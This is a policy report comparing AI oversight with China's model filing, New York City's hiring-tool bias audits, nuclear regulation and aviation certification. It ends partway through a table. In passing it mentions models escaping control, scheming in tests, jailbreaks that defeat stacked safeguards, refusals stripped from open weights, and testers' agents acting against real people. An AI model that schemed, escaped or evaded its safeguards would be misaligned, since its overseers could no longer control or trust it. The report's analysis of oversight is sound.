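In 2026 the Ministry of Public Security had local police inspect models and services that had completed filing or registration. More than 60% of the inspected companies had problems with the sources, labelling or use of their training data, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*. One leading developer had left the vetting and training of its outside data labellers entirely to a supplier. More than 200 services lacked proof that they had met China's cybersecurity grading rules. The ministry's cybersecurity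 bureau concluded that filing is an entry procedure and does not prove that a service is safe.

The figure may include minor faults, but it is awkward for the CAC because the standard covers training data. Officials can easily repeat the test of a chatbot's answers by asking it questions, but they depend largely on the company's records to check its training data, and the police found companies whose written policies did not match what they did. The bureau also thought that most companies still concentrated on the answers, trying to make models "say fewer wrong things", and had too little control over where data went.

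Like any audit finding, a clearance covers only the version officials examined. Under the standard, the company should repeat its own assessment after an important update. Pi and colleagues note that the company must also report changes to its filed information within ten working days.

### Dangerous capabilities and loss of control

Chinese officials have written about more extreme risks since 2024. That September, a safety framework issued under the CAC's guidance said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

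The third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), comes from TC260, the technical committee that also prepared the national standard. It warns in its preface that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace and that people may lose the ability to predict or control how it develops. It also covers automated cyberattacks and has an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. But the framework is meant to build consensus on good practice, and applicants for clearance still prepare for the 31 types of risk, which do not include loss of control.

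China may introduce binding rules for AI agents. In a May 2026 policy, it told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and officials have started to draft a mandatory safety standard (The Standard, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). A separate state-led benchmark for large models covers more familiar problems, such as data leaks and invented answers (Chen, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, 2026).

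*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that the existing system of assessment before release, monitoring and rapid response could be extended to more severe threats. This is plausible, since the CAC already gets access to models before launch and can make a company wait. But tests of dangerous abilities, such as the British institute's simulated networks, are expensive to run, unlike question banks. The CAC would also need helpful-only copies of the models and more specialised testers.

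Critics object to political control of chatbot answers, which the procedure already achieves. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes tests in which three Chinese chatbots followed the official line on the political system and territorial claims, answers that count as successes under the standard. Woo (2025), in *China is worried AI threatens party rule*, reports that officials in Beijing fear chatbots could lead people to question Communist Party rule, but do not want to regulate so heavily that China falls behind the United States. In 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to simplify filing and reduce its cost to companies.

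### Models that anyone can download

The interim measures apply only to services for the mainland public. Under that wording, a developer does not need clearance to publish a model's weights, but a company that runs the model for mainland users must file it. Someone who downloads the weights abroad can remove the refusals that a chatbot must give to pass the Chinese security assessment.

The government is developing a separate control through export law. In October 2026 it proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some for generating malicious code, which the commerce ministry said could be used against critical infrastructure. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered open releases under the new procedure, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The ministry plans to encourage such releases by giving them automatic licences.

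## New York City's hiring-tool audits and what AI auditors say about their work

Since 5 July 2023, New York City employers that use certain automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote have had to hire a private, independent auditor every year to check the tools for bias by race and sex. Employers must also publish the results. No official has to approve the tools or the audit results, whereas in China companies test their own models and officials check the results before launch.

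Hiring tools are much simpler than frontier models, and discrimination in hiring is a very different problem from a cyberattack. But Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems, and researchers have since counted the audits, checked the arithmetic and interviewed the auditors. Most of what they found is discouraging. When students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, only 18 had posted an audit.

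### What the law requires

*Local Law 144 of 2021*, proposed by Laurie Cumbo and other city council members, covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring and promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, applies that phrase to a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on something else, such as an interviewer's opinion.

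The auditor cannot be someone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer, or has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, according to Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring*. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. The employer usually chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor the reason to be lenient that Stein and colleagues describe.

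Employers must also tell applicants that they use such a tool. Applicants can ask for a different procedure, but the employer does not have to offer one unless another law requires it.

Most employers rent their tools from software companies. The law puts no duties on these vendors, many of which are outside the city's jurisdiction. An employer that breaks the law risks a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. The law does not require an employer to stop using a tool, however badly the tool does in its audit.

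### The impact ratio

The audit rests on one number, the *impact ratio*. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor works out the share of each group that the tool lets through and divides it by the share for the most successful group. Here is an invented example:

| Group | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 200 | 84 | 42% | 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84 |

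The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations, such as Asian women. Under the *four-fifths rule*, US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning that a procedure may be discriminatory. A ratio above 0.8, like the women's in the example, does not prove that the procedure is fair.

Suppose another 40 applicants did not state their sex. The auditor has to report how many there were but leaves them out of the calculation, so the published impact ratio for women is still 0.84. If all 40 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 84 out of 240, or 35%, and their impact ratio would fall to 0.70. If all 40 were women who advanced, the ratio would be 1.03.

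Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, made this calculation for real audits. They collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Where the audits gave enough information to calculate a range, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, in which all the applicants with missing data belong to one group. When the researchers assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure dropped to 28%.

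For tools that give applicants a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss differences among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The two shares are equal, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, women have a third of the men's chance of an interview.

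The city prescribes how to calculate the ratio but sets no pass mark, so nobody can fail the audit. Under the ISO/IEC definition, an auditor assesses whether something fulfils a requirement, so the city's audit is closer to an evaluation that the employer has to publish. One auditor still declared that tools had "passed", even where the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published case of that auditor failing a tool.

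### Employers decide whether the law applies

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers between 24 October and 9 November 2023. They searched as a determined applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found audits for 18 employers and notices to applicants for 13, with only 11 employers having both. Fourteen of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time had posted an audit.

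The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use automated tools, and others may have decided that their tools were not covered. Some notices may have gone only to people who applied, which the students did not do. The study's title refers to this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. The sample also came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about other jobs, such as warehouse work.

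Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York. Another had published an audit with a long disclaimer explaining why it believed the tool was not covered. Two employers can use the same vendor's model and have different duties because, under the law's definition, coverage depends on how much weight their managers give the score, which applicants cannot observe.

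In *Auditing Work* (2024), an interview study, one auditor also called the definition a source of "huge loopholes", and participants who knew how the city drafted the law blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers. However, Hunton Privacy Blog's *NYC DCWP Adopts Rules to Implement Law Governing Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) notes that the final rules dropped a technical condition about how a tool's makers had refined it, which brought more software within the law. The rules kept the condition about "substantially assisting" a decision, which civil society groups had warned employers would use to exempt themselves.

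Even employers that accept that the law applies have a reason not to publish their audits, because a low impact ratio can become evidence in a discrimination case, which may cost far more than the city's penalty. Auditors told interviewers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also thought many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would break the four-fifths rule, yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports the students found were below 0.8. One employer had taken its report down before the study began, and an archived copy showed low ratios for two groups.

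Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the 116 audits they examined. The two results differ less than they seem to, because an audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough to count it towards the 53%. If employers withhold their worst audits, both figures make the tools look better than they are.

### What the auditors got to see

*Auditing Work* draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. The researchers sent 42 invitations, and some firms with published audits did not take part. Participants said the calculation was easy but the data was hard to get.

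The employer has to commission the audit, but the vendor often has the data. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get it. Others found that confidentiality agreements between the employer and the vendor impeded access. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out, the city's rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to the tool, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. That discretion would be sensible if auditors had a right to the data, but they don't, so they have to negotiate for it.

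Auditors also have to decide which data to use, with very little guidance. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows from a client's records that would give excellent results. The rules forbid guessing an applicant's race or sex, but interviewees said that people still inferred both from names. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half the population is.

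An employer may also rely on an audit that uses other employers' data only if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. This is reasonable for a company that has just bought the software and has no records yet, but it can make audits hard to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues found reports from different employers with many identical results, and they often could not tell how much of an audit concerned the employer that had posted it.

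When there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data, as 16% of the audit reports did. In one case the test data were random scores, which will generally show no bias however the tool treats real applicants.

Auditing firms know about these weaknesses. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their firm, Eticas.ai, built to automate the city's tests. They list the data requirements, the reliability of the data and the impact ratio itself among the problems that other cities should address before copying the law.

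### Complaints that did not reach the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a report that called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective".

The department mostly waited for complaints, and hardly any came. At one point a department spokesperson said the city had received none, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. People who do not know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain. Complaints may also get lost at the city's 311 helpline. When the comptroller's staff phoned it with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

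The department had also looked at 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, carries out many of these audits.) The names of the 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. Because all 32 had published audits, the department's check left out the companies most likely to be ignoring the law.

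The city's Office of Technology and Innovation had agreed to help the department assess tools, and the department had a workbook for investigations, but its staff made little use of either.

The department's legal power to investigate is less clear. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving it no authority to investigate on its own initiative, while the comptroller concluded that it could look for violations without waiting for a complaint but rarely did so. The comptroller's view seems more likely, because the department had already reviewed 32 companies that no one had complained about. The department blamed limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but it would have had trouble finding any with so few complaints and such a weak review.

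The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to record complaints properly, get technical advice and ask companies to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that didn't rely on complaints. It also would not commit to investigating all the cases the comptroller had found.

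Since then the department has gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In September 2026 he announced a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists with an initial budget of $4 million, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). The division could fill the gap in expertise, but its staff will also work on other matters, such as delivery workers' pay.

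Connecticut and Illinois have been slow to copy New York City's audit requirement. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 borrows from the city's law but requires employers to notify people about automated tools rather than audit them, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Illinois's draft rules also concentrate on detailed notices, but the state has banned AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment, which the city's audit law does not do.

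### Skills, training and certificates

The New York interviews also showed little agreement about what an auditor does. Some participants calculated the ratios and wrote the report. Others prepared a company's data beforehand, advised it on how to reduce bias, or certified that somebody else had done the audit properly. Several combined these jobs. Two sold advice and refused to call themselves auditors, because they believed an auditor should judge a system without giving advice. They also found advising more lucrative than auditing.

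American law bars independent financial auditors from selling certain other services to the clients they audit. New York City requires bias auditors to be independent but has no similar ban. One auditor argued that working closely with clients had improved their data and therefore the audit. That may well be true, but the auditor is then partly checking its own work. The later discussion of the White House accord covers experiments on who pays the auditor and proposals to license auditors.

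For *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, interviewed 15 people who audit AI, evaluate models, write standards or train auditors. Interviewees agreed that an audit requires technical skill and knowledge of law, policy and how companies manage risk. They doubted that one person could have all of these in depth and preferred teams of specialists. Such teams need people who can turn a legal duty into a test, and a small firm may not be able to afford all the specialists it needs.

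Auditing hiring tools only partly prepares someone to audit frontier models. A hiring tool does one job, and auditors have fairly settled methods for checking it. A general-purpose model can do thousands of jobs and may answer the same question differently each time, so its testers need to be good at writing prompts and at noticing when a small change in wording changes the result. One interviewee thought the methods for testing AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If that is roughly right, even skilled chatbot testers would need to learn mostly new methods to test agents.

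Nearly all interviewees favoured certificates for auditors, but they disagreed on who should issue them, and many suggested their own organisation. Training schemes already exist, including those run by ForHumanity and by BABL AI, one of the main auditors in New York. Clients may not be able to tell a demanding certificate from a worthless one. Experienced auditors also have little reason to get certified, so a certificate could mark its holder as a beginner. What a course teaches about frontier models may be out of date within a year or two.

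Several interviewees saw a related weakness in ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. They said an auditor can mark a requirement as met once a process exists, however poor it is. One said that doing "the littlest amount" and doing an enormous amount both count as compliance. A government relying on such a standard would learn that a developer has a procedure for approving releases, but not whether anyone follows it when a test goes badly.

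More firms offer AI assurance than have expertise in frontier models. Groves and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 companies in the United Kingdom offer AI assurance goods or services, of which about 80 specialise in it. Most of these firms could not judge whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon. The public may overestimate how much AI is checked, since 53% of respondents in one British survey wrongly believed that AI tools need a certificate before they go on sale.

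Lara Groves was the lead author of both interview studies, which together covered 31 people who had agreed to talk. The New York researchers found some participants through their own contacts and through other interviewees. The large consulting firms were not doing these audits at the time, so they do not appear. Many participants sell audits, training or certificates, so their support for more of these is unsurprising. Their complaints about vendors and loose rules are more credible because other evidence, such as the published audits, supports them. Neither study can show how common a problem is, and neither focused on government inspectors, who may have legal powers that private auditors lack.

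### How much of a frontier model an auditor should see

The New York auditors mostly worked with a tool's results, so they could find that it rejected more women than men but often not why. Suppose the tool marks applicants down for gaps in their employment, which are more common among mothers. An auditor with only the results would have to guess at this cause, but one who could study how the tool calculates its scores might find it and tell the vendor what to change.

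Casper and colleagues make a broader version of this argument for modern AI. They say an auditor with only black-box access can prove that a model is dangerous but can offer only weak evidence that it is safe. One reason is that safety training can hide an ability that an auditor with white-box access can bring out by training the model further.

Developers accept some of this. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier models, describes how its members use outside assessors. It acknowledges that safety training often changes a model only superficially, leaving harmful abilities within reach. It also recognises that assessors may need more than the public product. Repeating a developer's test requires a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, while reviewing the developer's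 reasoning requires its risk analyses and the criteria it used to decide on a release.

But the Forum wants developers to provide "only the minimum information necessary" and to protect training data and model weights, mainly for security reasons. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's monitoring, and each outside organisation that holds a copy is another possible target for theft. The Forum therefore wants assessors to show that they can handle sensitive material before they receive any. It adds that few organisations can do this work securely and well, and that some tests depend on company technology that developers cannot safely share.

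Outside testers make mistakes. In 2026 a testing partner accidentally left Claude connected to the internet, and the British institute's agents acted against real people and organisations during an evaluation. Neither incident involved stolen weights, but both support the demand that testers prove their security first.

The security argument is more relevant to how auditors get access than to whether they should have it. Auditors can study a model's weights in a secure room or remotely without holding a copy. Trade secrets are harder to protect this way, because an auditor who learns how a company trains its models may later take that knowledge to a competitor. Confidentiality agreements and the waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues propose would reduce that risk.

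Who decides how much access an auditor needs remains in dispute. The amount depends on what the auditor is supposed to conclude. Black-box access is enough to report that a few weeks of testing turned up no useful help with hacking, but not to conclude that the model lacks the ability. To conclude that, an auditor would want at least a helpful-only copy, and probably the right to train it further. The Forum says only that a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful", and leaves the decision to the developer.

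A developer that refuses deeper access could reasonably be held to the narrower conclusion. But a company may announce that outsiders tested its model without explaining how little they saw. In New York, a vendor similarly announced that its audit had ensured its screening was free from "any biases", although the public version of the audit apparently did not give the number of applicants in each group.

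The Forum's paper covers assessments that developers arrange for themselves and expressly excludes legal compliance checks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand the same access as a developer's own employees, and it does not have to accept a developer's view of the minimum access needed.

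## Nuclear power: licences, resident inspectors and safety cases

Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) work inside the power stations they check, unlike the auditors of New York's hiring tools, who have to negotiate for data. A company needs the NRC's permission to build a reactor and to run it, and the NRC can order a plant to shut down. Nuclear engineers have also spent decades working out how to show that a dangerous machine is safe enough, and AI researchers have borrowed two of their methods. *Probabilistic risk assessment* estimates how often a plant will have a serious accident, and a *safety case* is the operator's argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe.

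### Licences and inspectors

A company can apply for a construction permit and later for an operating licence. GAO explains that it can instead apply for a *combined licence*, which covers both and uses a standard reactor design. The NRC also examines and licenses the people who run the reactor. None of the four governments discussed earlier requires permission to train a frontier model, which is the equivalent of building a reactor.

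At least two *resident inspectors* are based at each operating plant, and specialist teams also visit. They check that valves close, water pumps work and electrical equipment can supply power in an emergency. *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026) quotes an NRC employee as saying that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find". The commission assesses each plant from these findings and from performance figures that the operator reports.

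The NRC can change, suspend or revoke a licence. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. The NRC had years of inspection records for the plant by then, whereas the Commerce Department had no such records on Anthropic when it restricted Fable 5.

Governments could copy the use of resident inspectors fairly easily, since the inspectors' work does not depend on a precise estimate of risk. Government staff based at an AI company could watch how it tests and uses models before release, which is when the hacking incidents of summer 2026 began. They would need a legal right to be there, and the government would have to rotate them so that they did not grow too close to the company.

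### Who pays for the regulator

The NRC has $971.5 million and funding for 2,802 full-time posts in fiscal 2026, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*. Industry fees cover $818.9 million, or 84%. Companies pay an annual fee of about $5.55 million for each of the country's 95 power reactors, and pay separately for licence reviews and inspections. The annual fees for two reactors exceed what Congress gave the American AI testing centre for the year.

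An operator cannot switch to a more lenient regulator, so these fees do not create the conflict of interest that a private auditor has. A similar charge on AI developers could pay for many more testers, but the government might not be able to keep them. Nuclear start-ups have been hiring NRC staff, and the NRC finds that the gap between government and private pay tends to widen as its staff gain experience.

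### What has changed since May 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's rules. According to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026), the order limits decisions on new reactors to 18 months and decisions on licence renewals to 12 months. The order enforces these limits by capping the fees the NRC can recover, so a slow review can cost the agency money.

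Reviews have become faster. In September 2026 the NRC approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small modular reactor, after 14 months, though it had once expected such a review to take 36. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an article that supports the reforms, also reports GAO figures showing that the NRC's staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026. The NRC dismissed only four people, and nine in ten of those who left had retired or resigned. Most of the officials and outside parties whom GAO interviewed were not worried about safety, but GAO thought it too soon to assess whether the NRC's efficiency measures would make up for the losses. Commissioner Bradley Crowell is more concerned. He told senators that the agency had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license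 applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

That rule, from October 2026, lets applicants reuse test data from Energy and Defense department reactor projects. The NRC says it will still review each application independently. In November it published another rule, which limits its outside committee of safety experts to "novel or noteworthy" issues and reviews required by law. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the change will take effect in February 2027 unless the commission receives significant objections.

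The NRC (2026) announced in March that it would cut routine inspection hours at plants that are already running by an estimated 38%. An NRC commissioner put the earlier total at about 2,000 hours per site each year, so roughly 1,240 would remain. The NRC also plans to have operators run the mock attacks that test a plant's guards by 2028, and to observe these drills instead of leading them, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

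The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* defends the cuts with 25 years of records, which show that plants have improved since 2000 and that some inspections take a lot of time but find very little. Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the commission, points to Fukushima, where the operator's self-inspections overlooked safety problems before the 2011 meltdown. The records are a good reason to move inspectors away from areas where they rarely find anything. But plants may perform well partly because they expect inspectors, and the records can't show how much of the improvement would last without them. An AI regulator deciding where to inspect less would have no comparable records.

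### Estimating the chance of a meltdown

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it needs cooling even when the electricity fails. Suppose a plant takes its power from the grid and has two diesel generators as backup, plus a pump that runs on the reactor's own steam. Engineers want to know how often all of these will fail together.

They draw a *fault tree*, a diagram that works backwards from the accident to the failures that could cause it. Where several things must all fail, the engineers multiply the probabilities. Where any one of several failures is enough, they add them, which is accurate enough when the probabilities are small. The figures in this example are invented:

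| Event | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The grid fails | – | 0.04 a year |
| Both generators break down separately | 0.02 × 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Contaminated fuel stops both generators | – | 0.0006 |
| No generator works, for either reason | 0.0004 + 0.0006 | 0.001 |
| The steam-driven pump fails | – | 0.05 |
| The core overheats | 0.04 × 0.001 × 0.05 | 0.000002 a year |

The engineers expect this accident at the plant once in 500,000 years. If they had forgotten that both generators burn the same fuel, they would have calculated once in 1.25 million years. A fuel problem that stops both generators is a *common-cause failure*, which can defeat several safeguards at once. Engineers can include such a failure in the calculation only if they have thought of it.

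The engineers do the same for broken pipes, fires, earthquakes and other possible causes, then add the results to get the plant's *core damage frequency*. The NRC's usual benchmark is one accident in 10,000 years of operation, so the sequence in the example would equal 2% of that rate. If all 95 American reactors just met the benchmark, the country could expect about one damaged core per century.

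The NRC uses its safety goals to judge whether plants in general need new requirements, not as a simple pass mark (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). Britain instead sets limits on the risk to people. For a member of the public, a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

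### The British safety case

British nuclear regulation has used safety cases since 1965. Safety regulators traditionally relied on detailed design rules, but a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to argue that companies could follow the rules without thinking about everything that might go wrong. A safety case requires the operator itself to argue that its facility is safe.

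The operator of the plant with two generators might claim that the reactor will stay cool if the grid fails. The argument would be that three separate machines can keep the pumps running, and the evidence would include maintenance records, test results and the fault tree. An inspector from the Office for Nuclear Regulation could then ask whether both generators use fuel from the same tank, a question that someone checking against a rule requiring two generators might never ask. The inspector could withhold permission for the next stage of work until the operator had a good answer.

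The operator starts the safety case while designing the plant and keeps it up to date until the plant is dismantled. A bad safety case is what engineers call "paper safety", a long document that justifies a decision the company has already made. Buhl, Sett and colleagues acknowledge in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most people who use them think they do. Serious accidents are so rare that it would be hard to measure whether safety cases reduce them.

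### Safety cases for AI models

Buhl and colleagues propose that AI developers write a safety case before a major decision such as a release. An independent reviewer would test it, and the company's board or a regulator would decide. The case would have four parts, which they illustrate with an imaginary model:

- The *objective* is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million a year.
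- The *argument* is that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm, even if someone tries to make it do so.
- The *evidence* includes test results, reports from outside testers and the opinions of experts on which abilities would be dangerous.
- The *scope* covers a model that people use through the company's servers, with an AI assistant watching for misuse. It allows for a year of better prompts and tools, after which the company must write a new case.

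The easiest safety argument to test is that a model is unable to cause serious harm, but this is ceasing to be true of strong models. A developer could hardly make that argument about cyberattacks after GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the British institute's hardest simulated network in every attempt. It would have to argue instead that its safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause harm. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for much more dangerous systems. Regulators would also need enough skilled staff to find the flaws in an argument that a well-funded company had spent months preparing.

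Safety cases have spread quickly in AI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety policies, and Britain's institute made them a research topic in 2024. In March 2026, Feakins, Habli and Morgan, York researchers who specialise in safety engineering and law, objected in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the AI versions leave out much of the established method. They mainly criticise the focus on release, where a developer tests a finished model, finds no serious problem and concludes that it is safe. An aircraft maker could not argue this way, because test flights are only part of the evidence that an aircraft is safe. Engineers make it safe by reducing the dangers at every stage of design.

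On this view, an AI safety case should begin before training. If the danger is that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, the developer should first consider what to leave out of the training data. It should then explain how later training and safeguards reduce the remaining risk, record who accepted the risk that was left, and keep checking after release. Feakins and colleagues also found a published example that cites evidence for a claim of "no risk" of novel cyberattacks without an argument for why that evidence is enough.

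Part of the disagreement is about emphasis, since Buhl and colleagues chose release as their main example but also note that some industries start a safety case before they build anything. The criticism still matters in practice, because a company that finds a dangerous ability only after an expensive training run has a strong reason to rely on safeguards instead of starting again.

The critics do not resolve the harder question of what counts as a hazard. Some AI safety cases consider only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal counts as a hazard only if it might do that much harm, and who should decide.

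### Can anyone calculate a model's failure rate?

Confirming the objective of one in ten million by observation alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 30 million years without such an event. Confirming the nuclear benchmark the same way would take the 95 American reactors more than 300 years without an accident. Nuclear engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators, which they can observe.

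A model's weights do not break one by one, and engineers cannot yet trace most dangerous behaviour to a component with a known failure rate. A power plant has a *design basis*, a defined set of conditions and accidents that it must withstand. Such a set is harder to define for a general-purpose model, because users can ask it almost anything and connect it to tools that its developer never tested. The model's operating record is also short, because a successor may replace it within months.

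The list of possible failures is also incomplete. Before the July 2026 escape, OpenAI could have put "the model escapes" into a fault tree, but it would have had to guess the probability because it did not know about the flaw its models would use.

Test results alone do not give a yearly risk. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research that cut the rate of *scheming* (secretly pursuing goals the developer did not intend) in tests from over 10% to under 1%. To estimate a yearly risk from such a figure, a developer would also need to know how often similar situations arise in real use and how often they end in harm.

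Developers also can't simply multiply the failure rates of their safeguards to get a combined rate. If a model's training and a separate classifier each miss 1% of dangerous requests, the two together miss one in 10,000 only if their failures are independent. A single jailbreak might get past both, much as contaminated fuel can stop both of a plant's backup generators, and attackers deliberately look for jailbreaks that defeat every safeguard.

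One reply is that early reactors had no long record either. The first full risk assessment of American reactors, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, appeared when the commercial industry was less than two decades old. The team, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, used failure data for similar equipment in other industries and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of reactor operation. In 1978 a review panel concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down.

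This history partly supports the reply. Engineers learned a lot about which accidents to worry about, and regulators did not wait for perfect numbers before licensing plants. But Rasmussen's team could borrow data on pumps and valves from other industries, while AI developers have no other industry to draw on. Early regulators also relied on protections that did not require knowing the exact probability of an accident, such as strong containment buildings. For AI, secure test environments and limited early access could play a similar role.

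Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise in which a company or, preferably, a regulator decides how much risk is acceptable, then works out roughly which abilities would push a model over that limit. Day-to-day decisions would depend mainly on tests for those abilities, which are easier to measure than risk. The rough risk estimates would still influence which abilities are treated as too dangerous, and a company that produced them would have a reason to make them low.

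Nuclear regulators cannot estimate the frequency of terrorist attacks from equipment records, so the NRC defines a *design-basis threat*, a set of hypothetical attacks that every plant must be able to defeat, and checks it against current intelligence. An AI regulator could similarly specify an attacker's skill, time and budget and require a model's safeguards to stop that attacker. The regulator would still have to choose the right attacker, but a developer would know in advance what its model had to withstand, which Anthropic did not know in June 2026.

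## Aviation: type certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

An American airliner needs government approval before it can carry passengers, as a reactor does before it can run. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leaves most of the detailed checking to the manufacturers' own employees. Flying became very safe under this system, but two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months of each other, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software pushed the aircraft's nose down until the pilots lost control. The FAA had approved this software without fully understanding it.

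### From a design to a finished aircraft

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the certification process into seven phases. A manufacturer begins by briefing the FAA and applying for a *type certificate*, the approval of a design. The FAA then sets the *certification basis*, the rules the design must meet. If the rules do not cover a feature of the aircraft, the FAA can write special conditions for it.

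Next, the manufacturer writes plans for how it will show compliance with each rule, whether by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. For a new kind of battery, a special condition might require the casing to contain a fire, and the manufacturer might plan to test this by setting a battery on fire. Once the FAA has accepted the plans, it inspects prototypes to check that they match the design, authorises flight tests and reviews the results. If it is satisfied, it issues the type certificate.

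A good design can still be badly built, so the manufacturer also needs a *production certificate*, which the FAA grants after auditing the factories and quality controls. Each finished aircraft also needs an *airworthiness certificate* confirming that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

The FAA continues to oversee aircraft after delivery. If a fault appears in service, the FAA can ground the whole fleet or issue an *airworthiness directive*, which legally requires owners to inspect or repair their aircraft. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the FAA gives this oversight priority over issuing new certificates because it has the greatest immediate effect on safety.

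### One failure in a billion hours

The more harm a failure could do, the less likely it has to be. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance that accompanied a rule change in 2024, gives approximate limits for each hour of flight:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
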